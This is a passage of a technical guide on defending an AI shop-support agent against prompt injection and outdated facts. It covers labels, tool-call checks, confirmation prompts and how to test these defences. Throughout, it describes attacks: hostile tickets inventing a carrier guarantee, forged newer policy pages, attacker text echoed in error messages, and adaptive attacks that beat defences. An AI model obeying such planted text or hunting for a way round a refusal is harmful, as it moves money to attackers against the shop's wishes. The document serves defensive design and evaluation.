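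Secrecy has a similar gap. FIDES controls what an agent puts in a message, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn secret information. If the agent contacts a fraud team only after finding a suspicious payment, the call reveals the finding. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because preventing it would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret.

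### When almost everything becomes untrusted

Cautious labeling can spread the label `outside` to the rest of the conversation once a model reads one ticket, even to values the ticket didn't affect. If the agent then refuses most refunds, the shop would probably turn the checks off.

Labelling parts of a document separately helps. A customer writes the body of a ticket, but the shop's software writes its date and account number, so those fields can keep the label `shop`. Costa and colleagues also describe a method that finds the messages that influenced a model's answer and generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer takes its label from fewer sources, but the method requires more computation.

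Another option is to let a person endorse a document. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks. Without endorsement, opening the email makes the agent's conversation untrusted, and the agent has to ask for approval ten times. If the user reads the email first and endorses it, the agent asks only once. Endorsement gives the whole document more authority, so someone who approves it without reading it carefully may also approve a hidden instruction.

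PRUDENTIA gives the model the labels and rules so that it can take them into account when planning. With o3-mini, an agent that had to ask for approval before every important action finished 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, FIDES reached 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA reached 59.1%. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 compared with 36.8), though it completed slightly fewer tasks overall.

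These figures make labels look less burdensome than earlier tests did. In those tests, such defences lowered task completion by up to 30%, but the protected agent could not ask anyone for approval, and the unprotected agent it was compared with did not need any. Many companies already require approval before an agent changes anything. For them, labels can reduce the number of approval requests, and people who see fewer requests are more likely to read each one properly.

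A developer could also raise a document's label when a classifier finds no injection in the document. That would let more refunds through, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the classifier.

### Trusted sources can be wrong or out of date

A label shows where a value came from, not whether it's true. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, distinguishes text that influenced an action from evidence that justifies it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause a refund without justifying it. A complete record would let staff trace the refund to the note, but they would still have to check whether the note was true.

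An intruder who can edit the policy page can add text that gets the label `shop`, and the shop's staff can make mistakes on that page. The label only reflects the shop's decision to rely on that source.

Outdated information is a more common problem. The old policy page, with its limit of 200 dollars, came from the same staff and system as the new one. Both have the label `shop`, so a refund of 150 dollars based on the old page would satisfy every trust rule in this section. The record therefore needs the dates and version numbers described earlier, and a separate rule for combining them.

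Suppose the agent read version 7 of the policy on 28 November and saved a note that refunds below 200 dollars don't need approval. On 5 December, it relied on that note to refund the chair.

| | Saved policy note | Order for the chair | Decision to refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust label | `shop` | `shop` | `shop` |
| Last checked | 28 November | 5 December | 28 November |
| Valid until | 30 November | Next change to the order | 30 November |
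| Versions used | Policy 7 | Order 3 | Policy 7 and order 3 |

The decision takes the least trusted label, the oldest check and the earliest end date. That end date has passed, so the software should refuse the refund and give the model the current policy. If the agent saved the note before the shop announced the change, the note may have no end date, so the software should also compare version 7 with the current version, 8.

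These records have to stay with a value when the agent saves it. NeuroTaint stores its labels with each memory and restores them in later sessions. The shop could store version numbers the same way, so that when staff replace a policy page, the software can find every saved note and summary that used the old version and delete them or have them rebuilt.

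## Validating the parameters of a tool call

Parameter validation uses ordinary software to check the values in a tool call before the call runs. The software checks whether each value is acceptable, regardless of how the model arrived at it. A value can come from a trusted, current source and still be wrong for the call. For example, the agent might take a genuine price from the order database and put it in a refund for a different order.

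### Seven checks, cheapest first

The shop's software can run its checks in order of cost and stop at the first failure:

```
1.  structure      Does the call have every required parameter
                   and no unknown ones?
2.  values         Does each value have the right type, fall within
                   its range and appear on any list of permitted values?
3.  existence      Is there an order with this number?
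4.  consistency    Do the parameters fit the order and one another?
5.  current rule   Does the refund obey the limit now in force?
6.  permission     Does the order belong to the logged-in customer?
7.  confirmation   If a person must approve the refund, have they?
```

Checks 1 and 2 need only the tool schema and take almost no time. Checks 3 to 6 need a few database lookups, and check 7 needs someone's attention. The lookups must go to the live system, as with the rereading described earlier.

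The consistency check compares the amount with the price of the order, minus anything the shop has already refunded. It can also require a late delivery date before it accepts the code `LATE`. The limit in check 5 should apply to the total refunded on an order. Otherwise the agent could get around a limit of 100 dollars by refunding 75 dollars twice.

Consider three calls:

```
A  create_refund(order_id="5512", amount="64 dollars")

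B  create_refund(order_id="5601", amount=150.00,
                 reason_code="DAMAGED_IN_TRANSIT")

C  create_refund(order_id="7781", amount=100.00,
                 reason_code="DAMAGED_IN_TRANSIT")
```

Call A is malformed. It fails check 1 because it has no reason code, and it would also have failed check 2 because the amount is text instead of a number.

The agent wrote call B after reading the old policy page. The chair cost 150 dollars, so the call passes the first four checks. Check 5 then reads the current limit of 100 dollars and sends the refund to staff. It would also send them the chair refund based on the invented carrier guarantee, since a customer's ticket can't change the limit in the database.

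A malicious ticket prompted call C while the agent was helping someone else. Order 7781 is real, it cost more than 100 dollars, and the amount is exactly at the limit. Check 6 stops the call because the order belongs to the attacker, not the logged-in customer.

An attacker who logs in and falsely reports a broken lamp could pass every check. The order is the attacker's own, the amount is below the limit, and no database records the lamp's condition. The shop would need the same precautions it uses without an agent, such as asking for a photo or limiting the number of claims per customer.

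In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) put similar checks between agents and their tools in τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service at a shop, an airline and a phone company. They wrote the rules in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, and proved that their software enforces the rules as written. They tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

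The software stopped 1,702 calls. In 572 of them the agent lacked authority, usually because the customer hadn't confirmed the action or didn't own the record. Another 551 didn't match the agent's tool schemas, so schema checks alone would have caught only about a third of the total. Many of the others skipped a necessary step, such as looking up the record, or broke a company policy.

Without these checks, agents made at least 33 forbidden changes, in about 2% of runs, compared with none when the checks were on. Task success was 72.7% without the checks and 70.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The proof doesn't show that the rules are complete, so a rule the shop forgets to write isn't enforced.

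### Forcing a call to fit the schema

Constrained decoding makes a model's output fit a schema during generation. A model generates one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The software keeps track of the output so far, rules out every token that would break the schema, and selects the next token from the rest.

Suppose the shop's agent uses constrained decoding with an up-to-date schema and has written `"reason_code": "DAMAGED`. It can't close the quotation marks there, because `DAMAGED` is no longer a permitted code, so it has to continue with `_IN_TRANSIT`. This would correct the old code without an error or a second call.

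The time that constrained decoding adds depends on the library. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) compared two libraries on five small models. XGrammar prepared each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed most models by less than 4%. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds per schema on average and slowed four of the five models by 9% to 13%.

Both libraries raised the share of valid outputs to 100% for every model, from as low as 78.6%. They corrected prices written as text, but they couldn't add missing calls or content. When the task was to search the web and send an email, one model still wrote only the search call, and another wrote both calls but filled the email with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

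In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured the same gap on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls. The last column covers requests for which no available tool was suitable.

| Model | Valid format, without and with constraint | Correct call, without and with constraint | Correctly made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5%, 100% | 52.0%, 57.5% | 91.5% |
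| Llama-3.1-8B | 100%, 100% | 55.5%, 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100%, 100% | 54.5%, 54.5% | 46.0% |

The constraint didn't change accuracy when the format was already valid. These are small models, and larger ones make fewer mistakes, but no model can determine from a schema which order the customer means. The last column shows that Mistral called a tool in more than half of the cases where it should have called none, which matters for an agent that can move money.

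*The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that constrained decoding does harm when it turns a visible format error into a valid but wrong decision. For example, a customer may want to return a lamp because they dislike the colour, but none of the shop's three reason codes covers that. An unconstrained model might write `CHANGED_MIND`, which the refund system would reject. A constrained model has to choose a permitted code, perhaps `WRONG_ITEM`, and the refund goes through. The shop could prevent this by adding the code `OTHER` and sending those refunds to staff.

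The software should still run checks 1 and 2 on constrained output. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), the structured-output modes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic support only part of the JSON Schema standard. *DConstrain* (2026) found 124 schemas for which XGrammar accepted output that violated the original schema. That search focused on difficult schemas, so it doesn't show how often this happens with simple ones.

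### Repairing calls after an interface changes

Software can also let the model write a faulty call and then help the model correct it. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested this approach on tools whose interfaces had changed but which still did the same job. They created three kinds of drift:

- **Description drift** adds outdated examples that use old parameter names.
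- **Schema drift** renames parameters, as if `order_id` became `order_number`.
- **Candidate-set drift** adds tools with overlapping descriptions, as if the shop introduced `create_store_credit` beside `create_refund`.

Their method, SchemaShield-Lite, requires no training:

```
1.  The model writes a call.
2.  Software checks the tool name, the required parameters
    and the structure.
        valid         → accept the call
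        no tool name  → ask the model to choose from the visible tools
3.  If errors remain, software gives the model the conversation,
    a short summary of the tool, the faulty call and a list of errors.
4.  The model writes the call again, once, for the same tool.
```

The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. On 300 conversations from DICE-BENCH, which spread the details of a request over several turns, repair raised post-drift accuracy from 0.717 to 0.813. On 200 BFCL requests, it raised accuracy from 0.580 to 0.805.

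Drift broke 22 calls on DICE-BENCH and 45 on BFCL that the model had previously got right. Repair recovered 19 of the 22 and 33 of the 45. It also fixed 10 calls on DICE-BENCH and 12 on BFCL that had been wrong before the drift, and it broke no correct calls.

A second attempt alone achieved much less than repair. In separate runs, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared repair with resending the same prompt, and with telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the tools.

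| Method | DICE-BENCH accuracy | BFCL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 0.713 | 0.590 |
| Same prompt again | 0.727 | 0.610 |
| Error notice and list of tools | 0.753 | 0.625 |
| SchemaShield-Lite | 0.813 | 0.795 |

Repair ran on 16% of the DICE-BENCH examples and 32% of the BFCL examples, and increased total token use by 33% and 47%, respectively. In a timed rerun of BFCL, each repair took 13 seconds on average, which added an average of about 3.5 seconds per request across all requests.

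On BFCL, giving the model the short tool summary before its first attempt raised accuracy after drift from 0.640 to 0.810 without any repair. This worked nearly as well as repair and needs no second call, so a developer should probably try it first.

Candidate-set drift lowered accuracy the most. On DICE-BENCH, one extra tool lowered it by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for outdated examples and 0.7 for renamed parameters. Added tools were also among the most harmful changes in MCPEvol-Bench.

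The evidence comes mainly from one small model. On BFCL, a larger Qwen model and Llama-4-Scout both started at 0.635, but Qwen improved to 0.845 while Llama-4-Scout reached only 0.665 because it often left out the tool name. GPT-4o-mini went from 0.840 to 0.860, which could be chance. The changes used in the tests were synthetic, although six of the 11 real changes that Chattopadhyay and colleagues found in Notion's and Stripe's records matched them directly.

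Repair is also limited to errors that the software can detect. After drift, 22 of the 85 wrong calls on DICE-BENCH and 11 of the 84 on BFCL passed validation, so the repair step never ran on them. Changes to what a tool does, such as a switch from dollars to cents, would produce more of these calls, but the study didn't include such changes.

### When to repair, refuse or ask

The right response depends on the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) separates temporary failures, which call for a retry, from errors that name a value to correct and errors that the agent can't fix. If the agent can't fix the error, it should stop and tell the user. Some errors are ambiguous and have no single correct response. If the shop's software retries a refund after a temporary failure, it still needs the one-time key described earlier.

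The shop could use these responses:

| Result of the checks | Response |
|---|---|
| The amount is "64 dollars" instead of a number | Let the model correct the call once |
| No order has that number | Ask the customer for the number |
| The amount is above the limit | Send the call to staff unchanged |
| The order belongs to another customer | Refuse, and record which documents the agent had read |
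| The policy database is unavailable | Pass the refund to staff |

An automatic repair may change how a call expresses the refund, but it shouldn't change who receives the money or how much they receive. In the carrier guarantee attack, check 5 rejects a refund of 150 dollars. If repair software then lowered the amount to 100 dollars, the call would pass, and the attacker would receive the money without staff seeing the claim.

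Sankar and colleagues tested software that takes a refused tool call and searches for a similar one that the rules permit. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a parameter's value, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method, which is sensible when policy allows only one method. But a permitted call isn't always what the customer wants. The search ran on saved conversations, so the test didn't show what would have happened if agents had used the repairs.

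Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that repair could also mask a malicious tool that someone has added to the list, and they recommend checking where new tools came from. This matters most in step 2 of their method, where the model may choose any visible tool.

Giving the model a reason for a refusal helps a little. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, agents that were told which rule they had broken and given a hint made 719 blocked calls, compared with 983 for agents told only that the call hadn't run. The agents given a reason and a hint later completed 9.1% of the refused actions properly, compared with 5.5% for the others. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. The shop should therefore end the refund attempt after an ownership failure instead of helping the agent try again.

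### Error messages that steer the agent

An error message goes into the model's input, so its wording can change what the agent does next. For *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 messages from 150 tool servers. Of these, 949 included a next step for the reader, and half of those steps depended on information the server couldn't have, such as whether the reader had a terminal.

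They then tested five recent OpenAI models that could act only by calling tools. When a login had expired and the message stated only the cause, the agents recovered in 82% of runs. Adding an instruction to run a terminal command lowered this to 45%. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%, even though it had a login tool that would have solved the problem. Naming that tool in the message brought the average recovery rate to 84%.

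Developers can word error messages to encourage an agent to fix the problem or to stop. When an agent lacked permission and the message stated only the cause, it gave up in at least 89% of runs, which is what the shop wants after a refusal. When the shop wants the agent to fix the problem, its message should name the tool to call.

The wording of the error message made little difference when the fault was in the call itself, such as a missing parameter. Even "Operation failed" led to recovery about as often as a detailed message. This seems to conflict with the drift study, in which detailed error messages helped a great deal. But Xu and Wu used much stronger models, and they inserted the faults themselves, so the models weren't correcting their own misunderstandings.

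An agent that follows helpful advice in error messages may also follow malicious advice there, and the shop's own validator could pass on an attacker's words. Suppose an attacker writes a ticket that gets the agent to put a whole sentence in `reason_code`. If the error message repeats the rejected value, the model receives the attacker's sentence in a message from the shop's software. The validator should instead use fixed wording that names the parameter and lists the permitted values.

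The shop can't rewrite another company's error messages, but it can filter them. Xu and Wu had a small model delete the suggested next steps before the agent read the message. This brought the recovery rate after an expired login back up to 82%, and filtering all 949 messages cost nine cents. They tested the filter only on messages written in good faith, so it may not stop a determined attacker.

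### Narrow tools and limited permissions

The shop can avoid some checks by letting the model set fewer parameters. It could replace `create_refund` with a narrower tool:

```
refund_damaged_item(order_id)
```

As suggested earlier, the shop's software would insert the price from the order database. It would also fill in the reason code and the original payment method, but it would still have to compare the price with the current limit.

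The tool should also use the customer's own access rights. If the database shows each session only the logged-in customer's orders, call C fails at check 3 because a lookup in that session won't find order 7781. Either way, checks 3 and 6 should return the same error message, or an attacker could use the difference to discover valid order numbers.

Narrow tools are less flexible. A customer who would accept 10 dollars for a scratched lamp would have to wait for staff, or the shop would need another tool for partial refunds. Each additional tool also gives the model another chance to choose the wrong one, as the results on candidate-set drift suggest. The shop can make wrong choices less likely by showing the agent only the tools it might need for the current request.

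A rule is also more reliable when it uses records instead of the conversation, because a customer can lie more easily than change a record. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforced retail rules by reading each order's original payment method from the system. Its airline rules depended on the customer's reason for cancelling, which had to be inferred from the conversation.

Permissions can limit the damage from whatever the checks miss. Sankar and colleagues gave agents read-only access in a second benchmark, DTap, which tests attacks on agents in several kinds of business. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but agents completed only 12.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 53.1%, because most tasks required write access. At a simulated phone company, where ordinary tasks rarely required it, the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4% and task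 completion stayed at about 75%. The shop could keep its agent read-only while it answers questions and switch on the refund tool only when a customer asks for a refund.

Read-only access didn't prevent attacks that worked through the agent's reply alone. For example, a support agent that can't issue refunds can still give customers dangerous advice or make false promises.

Developers also need to test narrow tools beyond the obvious cases. In one example from *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a coding agent built a retail support agent whose tools checked identity and ownership. The retail agent passed all ten of the coding agent's own tests but failed two-fifths of a separate set, which covered policy rules that the first ten did not.

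### How carefully people read confirmation prompts

Human confirmation takes more time than any other check, and people often approve requests without reading them closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command.

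The testers refused the commands only 13.6% of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also had no work of their own at risk. Even so, the decline over a session is a good reason to prompt users less often.

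People did better in a shorter test with plainer descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

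Letting people set rules in advance didn't help. In another group, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and 81% of their rules were "ask". When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. A shop that wants a firm limit should enforce it in software instead of relying on staff to apply it each time.

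The content of the prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four prompts, using 960 decisions made by 80 volunteers. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set, sometimes because of what the agent had done several steps earlier.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
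|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restrictions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when prompts gave them more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, though the prompt organised around the consequence was also quicker to read. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although such requests were far more common than they would be in ordinary work.

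For the 150-dollar chair, the shop's staff might see this:

```
Refund 150 dollars for one chair, order 5601?

Reason for asking     above the limit of 100 dollars
Price paid            150 dollars
Refunded so far       0 dollars
Agent relied on       customer ticket 8902, "carrier guarantee"
Official policy       no mention of a carrier guarantee
Can we undo it?       not after the bank has paid
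```

Ordinary software should fill in these facts from the shop's records, because a model that has read a hostile ticket could write a misleading summary. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action can be undone, so that people can take more care with actions that can't be.

Approval should cover only the exact refund the person saw. In Sankar and colleagues' system, a confirmation applies to one set of parameters and one version of the record, and the agent can use it only once. If the amount or the order changes afterwards, the software requires a new confirmation. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, also checks that the details the agent submits match those the customer confirmed.

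People may turn off approval prompts if they get too many. To keep the number low, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends automatically blocking forbidden actions and approving low-risk ones, and asking a person only about the rest. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had allowed the agent to act without asking.

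In the earlier example, the shop receives four requests a day for refunds between 100 and 200 dollars, few enough for staff to read each one properly. The shop could check whether they do by occasionally adding test requests that staff should refuse and counting how often they approve them.

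## Testing the safeguards together

Most of the results so far come from testing one safeguard at a time. The shop will run several at once, and one may stop another from working. For example, a filter that discards suspicious pages may discard the page that announces a new refund limit. The shop's developers therefore need to test the whole agent, from the customer's message to the final state of the refund system.

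### Four test conditions

The developers can take 300 past customer requests, replace the personal details, and write down the correct outcome of each one, such as a refund of a specific amount, a transfer to staff, or no action. They then run every request in four versions of a test copy of the shop, and reset the copy after each run.

| Condition | Customer tickets | Policy pages and other facts |
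|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary tickets | All current |
| Injected text | One hostile ticket added | All current |
| Outdated facts | Ordinary tickets | Some out of date |
| Both | One hostile ticket added | Some out of date |

Some hostile tickets should contain instructions and others only false information, like the tickets about the carrier guarantee. The outdated facts should include an old policy page beside the new one, an old page on its own, an old tool description, and an order that changes while the agent is working.

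The combined condition shows whether the two problems make each other worse. A hostile ticket might state that the refund limit is $200, and an old policy page would seem to confirm it. Suppose the agent makes a wrong refund in 1% of clean runs, 3% of runs with hostile text and 5% of runs with outdated facts. If the two effects only added together, the rate in the combined condition would be about 7%. A rate of 12% would mean the problems reinforce each other, and the developers should read those runs one by one.

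Using the same requests in every condition rules out easier questions as the cause of any difference in results. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, also proposes isolating one variable at a time, as part of an adaptive test method drawn from a study of 14 models.

The developers also need a run with every safeguard switched off. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which enforces rules on tool calls, in three AgentDojo settings. In the office setting, no attack succeeded with Progent on or off. The small model in the test read the planted text but did not act on it, so that setting provided no evidence about whether Progent blocks attacks.

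### What to measure

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | Runs that end in the correct state, including correct transfers to staff | All runs in that condition |
| Attack success rate | Runs that end with the attacker's goal achieved | All runs with a hostile ticket |
| Calls made on outdated facts | Executed calls that relied on a superseded fact | All executed calls |
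| Legitimate calls blocked | Correct calls that a safeguard refused or sent to staff needlessly | All correct calls that the agent attempted |
| Added time and cost | Extra seconds, tokens and staff minutes | The same requests without safeguards |

A call can rely on an outdated fact and still have the right effect. If the agent reads the old limit of $200 and refunds a $64 lamp, the customer gets the correct amount. The developers should count this call anyway, because the same fault would cause a wrong payment for the $150 chair.

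A single attack success rate could hide a weakness to one kind of attack, so it also helps to score two kinds separately. In the first, the agent makes a call the customer didn't request. In the second, it makes the customer's call with a value the attacker chose. *CounterSteer* (2026) scored both on five open models. Without a defence, attacks of the second kind succeeded 81% to 100% of the time when planted in web pages. Only a model trained with SecAlign reliably stopped them, and none of the defences applied while the model was running did.

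The choice of denominator matters just as much. In a public contest described below, people made 271,588 attempts, sent 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of judged entries. Narisetty and colleagues also recommend measuring how often the agent asks a person for approval, since a safeguard may look accurate only because staff are doing the work it should do.

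### How much 300 attempts can prove

Suppose that none of 300 attacks succeeds. If each had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^300. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%
```

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer.

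| Attempts, none successful | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether a 1% attack success rate is low enough depends on what the agent can do. If attackers sent the shop 100 hostile tickets a month, about one would succeed, at a cost of perhaps $100. For an agent that makes large bank transfers, one success a month would be far too many.

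The calculation also assumes that the attempts are really different. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large set of attacks may be one attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Suppose the 300 attempts are 30 attacks with ten rewordings each, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.5. They then provide about as much information as 55 independent attempts (300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)), and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5%.

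Small losses in usefulness are also hard to detect. If the safeguards lower task completion from 80% to 75%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 1,100 runs with the safeguards and another 1,100 without them, assuming the two groups use different requests. Running the same requests both ways usually takes fewer runs.

### Adding up layers of checks

Suppose the shop has two checks, each of which misses 10% of attacks. The share that gets past both depends on whether they miss the same ones:

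```
missed by both  =  missed by the first
                   × share of those that the second also misses

unrelated errors     10% × 10%   =   1%
identical errors     10% × 100%  =  10%
```

To measure how many attacks get past both checks, the developers should run both on every attack, including those that one check has already caught. If each check misses 30 of 300 attacks and 12 of those are the same, 4% get past both, whereas multiplying the two miss rates would suggest 1%. An attacker who can keep trying will look for the attacks that both checks miss.

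Overlap between checks has the opposite effect on legitimate calls, because it reduces the total number blocked. If two checks each block 2% of legitimate calls, together they block 2% if they block the same calls and 4% if they never block the same one.

The best pairs of safeguards use different information. For example, a classifier that reads the ticket has much less in common with a database check on the current refund limit than with a second classifier.

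### Results when attackers adapt

Testing with a fixed list of attacks measures how well a system resists those attacks, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on existing defences in AgentDojo. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li gave attacking models up to 15 rounds in each of 21 scenarios. Narisetty and colleagues rewrote a standard attack to get around Progent.

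| Test | Fixed attack or first attempt | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, average of the worst result for each defence, Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% |
| Jain and colleagues, range of success rates | 0% to 1% | 8.3% to 19.0% |
| Narisetty and colleagues, Progent with Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2% | 2.6% |

He and colleagues probably overstate how much adapting an attack raises its success rate. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because the model was vulnerable in them. Still, defences that let few fixed attacks succeed, including MELON, let up to 50% of adaptive ones succeed.

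Jain and colleagues' set-up is close to the shop's situation. The defending model remembered nothing from earlier rounds, as the shop's agent would treat each new ticket as a fresh case, while the attacker learned from every reply. Limiting how many tickets a new account can open would give an attacker fewer rounds to learn from. Pooling three attacking models yielded up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test that uses a single attacker will miss many weaknesses.

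Progent's result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Narisetty and colleagues tried one kind of adaptive attack on one small model, and they think their changes may have made the agent less likely to obey the planted text. Their company also sells security tools built on the same approach. In their test, task completion under attack fell from 45% to 27% with Progent, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls because a model wrote and updated the rules. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, which used handwritten rules, Progent used no extra tokens.

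In the largest of these tests, 464 people attacked 13 models in a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. An attack generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Success rates ran from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

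Only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but contestants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. They knew the exact tool call they had to cause and could read the conversation up to that point, which is more than most real attackers know. But each attack had to work in a single turn, so the contest didn't cover attacks that build up over a conversation.

A model with a low average attack success rate can also be weak in particular scenarios. Jain and colleagues found similar overall rates for Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The 95% ranges, 36% to 80% and 1% to 30%, are wide but don't overlap. A shop choosing between two models should therefore compare them on its own refund tasks.

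Checks in ordinary software have held up best. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The test covered only secrets leaked in replies, which are easier for software to detect than a wrong refund.

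The shop could let several attacking models try each goal up to 100 times in the test copy, and it should report the success rate by number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite attack success rates against Opus 4.5 as a coding agent of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. A ready-made attacker may work better against some models than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used Gray Swan's automated attacker on 85 recorded tasks and warns against close comparisons between models, partly because the attacker had been trained against Claude.

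### Labels and scores that flatter an agent

The test needs old pages without labels such as "legacy" or "deprecated", because the old pages that cause the shop trouble are mostly the ones nobody remembered to archive and label. Outdated documents in tests often carry such labels, which a model can use to avoid them. When Yadav removed such a label from an earlier benchmark, the accuracy of ordinary retrieval fell by up to 14 percentage points.

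An agent that may decline to answer can also seem safer than it is. In Yadav's test of changed configuration values, ordinary retrieval led to the outdated value 5% of the time when the model could decline and 35% when it had to answer. The developers should count refusals separately and test what happens when a customer insists on an answer.

StaleBench showed that good search results don't guarantee a good outcome when facts are outdated. Similarly, retrieving planted text doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested a model that summarised computer logs, some containing planted text. With one poisoned log among 50, the model received it in every run, but no attack succeeded. With repeated poisoned logs among 100, 1.2% of attacks succeeded. A test that checked only the search results would have recorded complete failure in both cases.

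By contrast, judging only the agent's next tool call misses a harmful call several steps later, the same effect achieved through another tool, and damage caused along the way, as Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* points out. The shop should compare the refund system's state before and after each run, as ReplayBench does with its simulated systems.

### When newer text wins too easily

Safeguards against outdated facts favour recent text, so they can also favour a page that an attacker has just planted. Korn's tests showed how much an attack can gain by presenting a false answer as the latest one. Automatic replacement makes such attacks more dangerous. MemStrata's rule for retiring old facts, for example, doesn't depend on who wrote the new statement. If the shop applied it to tickets as well as policy pages, a customer could retire the real refund limit by writing one sentence in a ticket.

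To detect this conflict, the developers can plant a forged policy dated later than the real one, then run the test with and without the preference for recent text. If attacks succeed more often with the preference, it is helping attackers.

The shop can settle the conflict by having software first keep only the sources entitled to set a refund limit, then pick the newest version among them. A ticket then can't replace a policy page, even if the ticket is newer. The software should take the date from the publishing system's records, because anyone can type a date into a document.

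### When approval delays a true update

Strict source lists and second approvals keep forged pages out, but they also delay genuine changes. At the four requests a day assumed earlier, if the second approval of the lower refund limit took two days, the agent would make about eight refunds that staff should have reviewed.

The shop can measure this by recording when each change took effect and when the agent first used it, then counting the calls in between. It should do the same for outside sources. If a delivery company moves its claims rules to a new website that isn't on the approved list, the agent may keep using the old rules for weeks, and no filter will flag the problem.

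A reasonable compromise is to let an unapproved update stop a payment but never authorise one. As soon as a staff member drafts a lower limit, the agent sends refunds above it to staff. A draft that raises the limit has no effect until someone approves it. Only staff accounts and known partners should be able to stop payments this way, or an attacker could halt refunds with a fake notice. An intruder with a staff account could still delay refunds this way, but not authorise them.

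### When cleaning removes dates and origins

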